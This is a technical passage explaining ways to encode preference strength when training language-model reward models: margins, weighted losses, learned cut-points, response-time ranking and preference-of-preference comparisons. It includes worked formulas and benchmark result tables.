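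The second question takes extra time, though, and people may misjudge how sure they are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites both problems as reasons to look for signs of preference strength that raters give without being asked.

### Strength as a margin or a weight

Many language-model datasets record strength in words, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". One way to use these answers is to require a bigger lead for a stronger preference:

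loss = -ln(1 / (1 + e^(m - d)))

where m is the margin. The developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four levels of preference. According to Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, they found that the margin could improve their helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs with a clear difference.

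The paper on HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded preferences, instead multiplies the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on how strong the preference is. This has the same effect as entering a strong preference three times. If three raters find the first response slightly better and one finds the second significantly better, the two sides have equal weight, and the loss is lowest when both responses get the same score.

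Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that both methods depend on numbers someone has to make up. Nobody knows whether "significantly better" should count for twice or three times as much as "slightly better", and changing the number of levels means choosing the numbers again. They make the same objection to a third method, which turns the levels into targets such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

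### Ordered categories

Afsharrad and colleagues' alternative is to learn the boundaries between the levels from the data. Their model places cut-points along the range of score differences. A difference between two neighbouring cut-points, a and b, makes the category between them the natural answer. The probability of that answer is

P(category) = 1 / (1 + e^(d - b)) - 1 / (1 + e^(d - a))

With one cut-point on each side of zero, this is the Rao-Kupper model. A seven-level scale has three on each side. The rater only has to choose a label, and training adjusts the cut-points along with the reward model.

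Training also needs a penalty on large cut-points. If every score difference already falls in the right category, multiplying all the scores and cut-points by ten makes the model's predictions more certain and lowers the loss, so without a penalty the scores and cut-points would keep growing. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a constant times the sum of the squared cut-points to the loss.

In their description, the middle category still covers both raters who find the responses about equal and raters who are unsure which is better, so fitted cut-points don't remove the need for a separate "can't tell" answer.

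### One pair, three codings

If a rater finds the first response slightly better, a developer could record this as a target of 0.7, a margin of 1, or a category between cut-points at 0.5 and 1.5. The table shows the slope of the loss at different score differences. Training raises the difference when the slope is negative and lowers it when the slope is positive.

| Score difference d | Target of 0.7 | Margin of 1 | Category from 0.5 to 1.5 |
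|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.20 | -0.73 | -0.44 |
| 1 | 0.03 | -0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | -0.27 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.28 | -0.05 | 0.89 |
| Difference with the lowest loss | 0.85 | None, larger is always better | 1.0 |

The target and the category both favour a moderate difference, though the category corrects a wrong one more strongly. The margin never corrects a difference for being too large. Its loss is the same as the loss for a top category that starts at d = 1, so it treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". This is a serious weakness for a developer who wants small preferences to stay small.

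### Comparing the codings on real ratings

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. People had rated the pairs in both datasets on a seven-level scale. The researchers then tested the reward models on two benchmarks, and the next table averages the results over the six combinations of model and dataset. The all-threshold loss adds a penalty for each cut-point where the score difference falls on the wrong side.

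| Coding | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Target between 0 and 1 | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weighted loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Fitted cut-points, same on both sides | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Fitted cut-points, separate for each side | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% |

Symmetric cut-points had the best average on both benchmarks and came first in seven of the twelve individual comparisons. But each result comes from one run, and the variation looks large. For one model trained on HelpSteer3, the symmetric version scored 76.4% on RewardBench, while the version with separate cut-points, which differs only in having three more parameters, scored 68.5%. Gaps of two or three points between codings could easily change with another run.

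The fitted cut-points were clearly better at predicting how strong a preference was. On 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric version predicted the right level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also added cut-points to the margin, weighted and target models after training, and the best of these reached 16% and 49%. That comparison may slightly understate how well the older codings can do, because the added cut-points came from the training pairs, where an overfitted model gives larger score differences than it does on new pairs.

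They also report that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, the two scores differed by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. The drop in the number of wrongly ranked pairs, from 433 to 282, is better evidence, because the average error depends on the scale of the scores. The penalty on cut-points keeps all of their model's scores small, while nothing comparable limits the plain model's scores. Dividing a model's scores by ten would cut its average error by 90% without changing any ranking.

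### Response time

People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference, so a developer could use response times to estimate how strong a preference is. But some raters are slower than others, and long texts take longer to read. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare response times only within a group of similar answers, such as those from one rater, and use only the order of the times.

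Suppose a rater takes 1.2 seconds to choose one winner and 2.3 seconds to choose another. The method puts the fast comparison first, the slow one second, and a dummy with a fixed score of zero last. If s is the winner's score minus the loser's, the probability of this order is

P(order) = e^(s_fast) / (e^(s_fast) + e^(s_slow) + 1) × e^(s_slow) / (e^(s_slow) + 1)

With s = 1.7 for the fast comparison and 0.5 for the slow one, the probability is 42%. If the two values were swapped, it would fall to 17%, even though the model would still pick both winners correctly. Training therefore gives the fast comparison a larger score difference. The dummy keeps both differences above zero. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so answers without a usable time can stay in the dataset.

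In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the times, showing that it came from the times. They gave each simulated group its own speed, but made the times within a group depend on strength of preference. For language models, they used agreement between raters instead of response time to indicate strength. The approach is promising for short clips, where reading speed matters less, but it still needs a test with real response times.

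Response time also doesn't replace a tie button. Every comparison in the ranking needs a winner, and a slow answer could come from a close pair, a confusing one or a rater who took a break.

### Which preference is stronger?

Chittepu and colleagues argue that people are better at comparing things than at placing them on a scale. Two raters may agree on which response is better and still give different ratings. They therefore suggest showing a rater two finished comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. If the rater finds that A beats B by more than C beats D, the loss is

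loss = -ln(1 / (1 + e^(d_weak - d_strong)))

The margin for the stronger pair is the score difference of the weaker pair. If the weaker pair's current difference is 0.8 and the stronger pair's is 1.5, the slope of the loss on the stronger pair is -0.33, compared with -0.18 under Bradley-Terry. Training holds the weaker difference fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

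They tested this by using DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by AI models. They used the gaps between those scores to decide which preferences were stronger, and tried two ways of pairing preferences for comparison: random pairing, which makes strong preferences appear more often, and equal pairing, which gives every preference the same number of weaker partners. The table shows win rates against plain DPO, as judged by a larger reward model.

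| Training | Test pairs ranked correctly | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | - |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Loss weighted by the score gap | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Comparisons of preferences, equal pairing | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Comparisons of preferences, random pairing | 71.1% | 62.4% |

Equal pairing improved the rankings by eight points, mostly on weak preferences, but random pairing produced better writing. Chittepu and colleagues think equal pairing made the model fit noisy weak preferences, which worsened its fit to strong ones. So the coding that scores best on held-out comparisons may not train the best language model.

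In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of preferences from a set of 5,000 and decided which preference in each pair was stronger. Random pairing won 62.2% of the time against plain DPO, compared with 56.9% for margins based on the original scores. On RewardBench, the methods were about equal. The researchers discarded ties between preferences, so this method also leaves some unclear answers unused.

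None of these labels came from people, and collecting them from people could take a lot of work. The first experiment used 120,000 comparisons of preferences, twice the number of original pairs, and a rater would have to read up to four responses for each comparison. In a smaller test with 7,500 original pairs and random pairing, one extra comparison per pair gave a win rate of 57%, slightly below the 60% for margins based on scores. The rate rose to 71% with two extra comparisons per pair and 77% with four. For a small project, asking raters to click "slightly better" is probably a better use of their time.

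### When a finer scale is worth it

Finer answers can make each label less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. A label of 0 or 1 then has a variance of 0.16 around the correct average of 0.8. If raters can also answer 0.5, and their answers still average 0.8, the variance can fall to 0.06. A scale that includes 0.8 can reduce it to zero.

Liu and colleagues' simulated comparison of labels with and without ties also included a five-level scale and a large reward model's exact estimates. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench after training on each type of label.

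| Possible labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact estimate | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option brought most of the gain. Going from three levels to five added less than one point for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma, even though these simulated raters used the scale perfectly on average. Real ratings don't come with correct numerical targets, which may be why targets between 0 and 1 did worst in Afsharrad and colleagues' comparison.

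Inconsistent raters can cancel out much of what a finer scale adds. If all seven levels are equally common, an answer can carry up to 2.81 bits of information, compared with 1.58 for win, tie or loss. But if each answer moves one level up or down at random, staying put when the move would take it off the scale, it carries exactly one bit less. The remaining 1.81 bits are only slightly more than an answer carries when raters use three options consistently.

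Afsharrad and colleagues added this kind of noise to their training labels and found little harm. Even when every label could shift, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. But shifting a label by one level never turns a win into a loss, and random shifts average out over many pairs.

Consistent differences between raters are harder to fix. One rater may save "significantly better" for huge differences while another uses it freely. If the first mostly sees coding questions and the second mostly sees poems, the model will learn that poems differ more in quality than code does. Neither a shared set of cut-points nor more ratings from the same two people can correct this. Fitting separate cut-points for each rater could help if each rater judges enough pairs. Comparing each rating only with others from the same rater, as *ResponseRank* does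 with response times, avoids the problem.

### Testing a model on equally good answers

Most of these experiments measure how often the better response gets the higher score. That doesn't show whether a reward model treats equally good responses alike. Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number below 10", and two reward models give these scores:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
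| 3 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 (wrong) | -1.0 | 0.0 |

Both models score every correct answer above the wrong one, so both have an accuracy of 100%. But Model B scores 2 eight points above 7, and 7 only one point above the wrong answer, 4. A language model trained on Model B's scores would learn to answer "2" every time, and would gain much more by switching from 7 to 2 than from 4 to 7.

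The Ties part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, tests whether models give equally correct answers similar scores. Such a test must also check how far correct answers score above wrong ones, because otherwise a model that gave every response the same score would look perfect. It works best with questions whose answers are clearly right or wrong, because testing a model on two essays that raters call equally good would rely on the same uncertain judgements that produced the labels.
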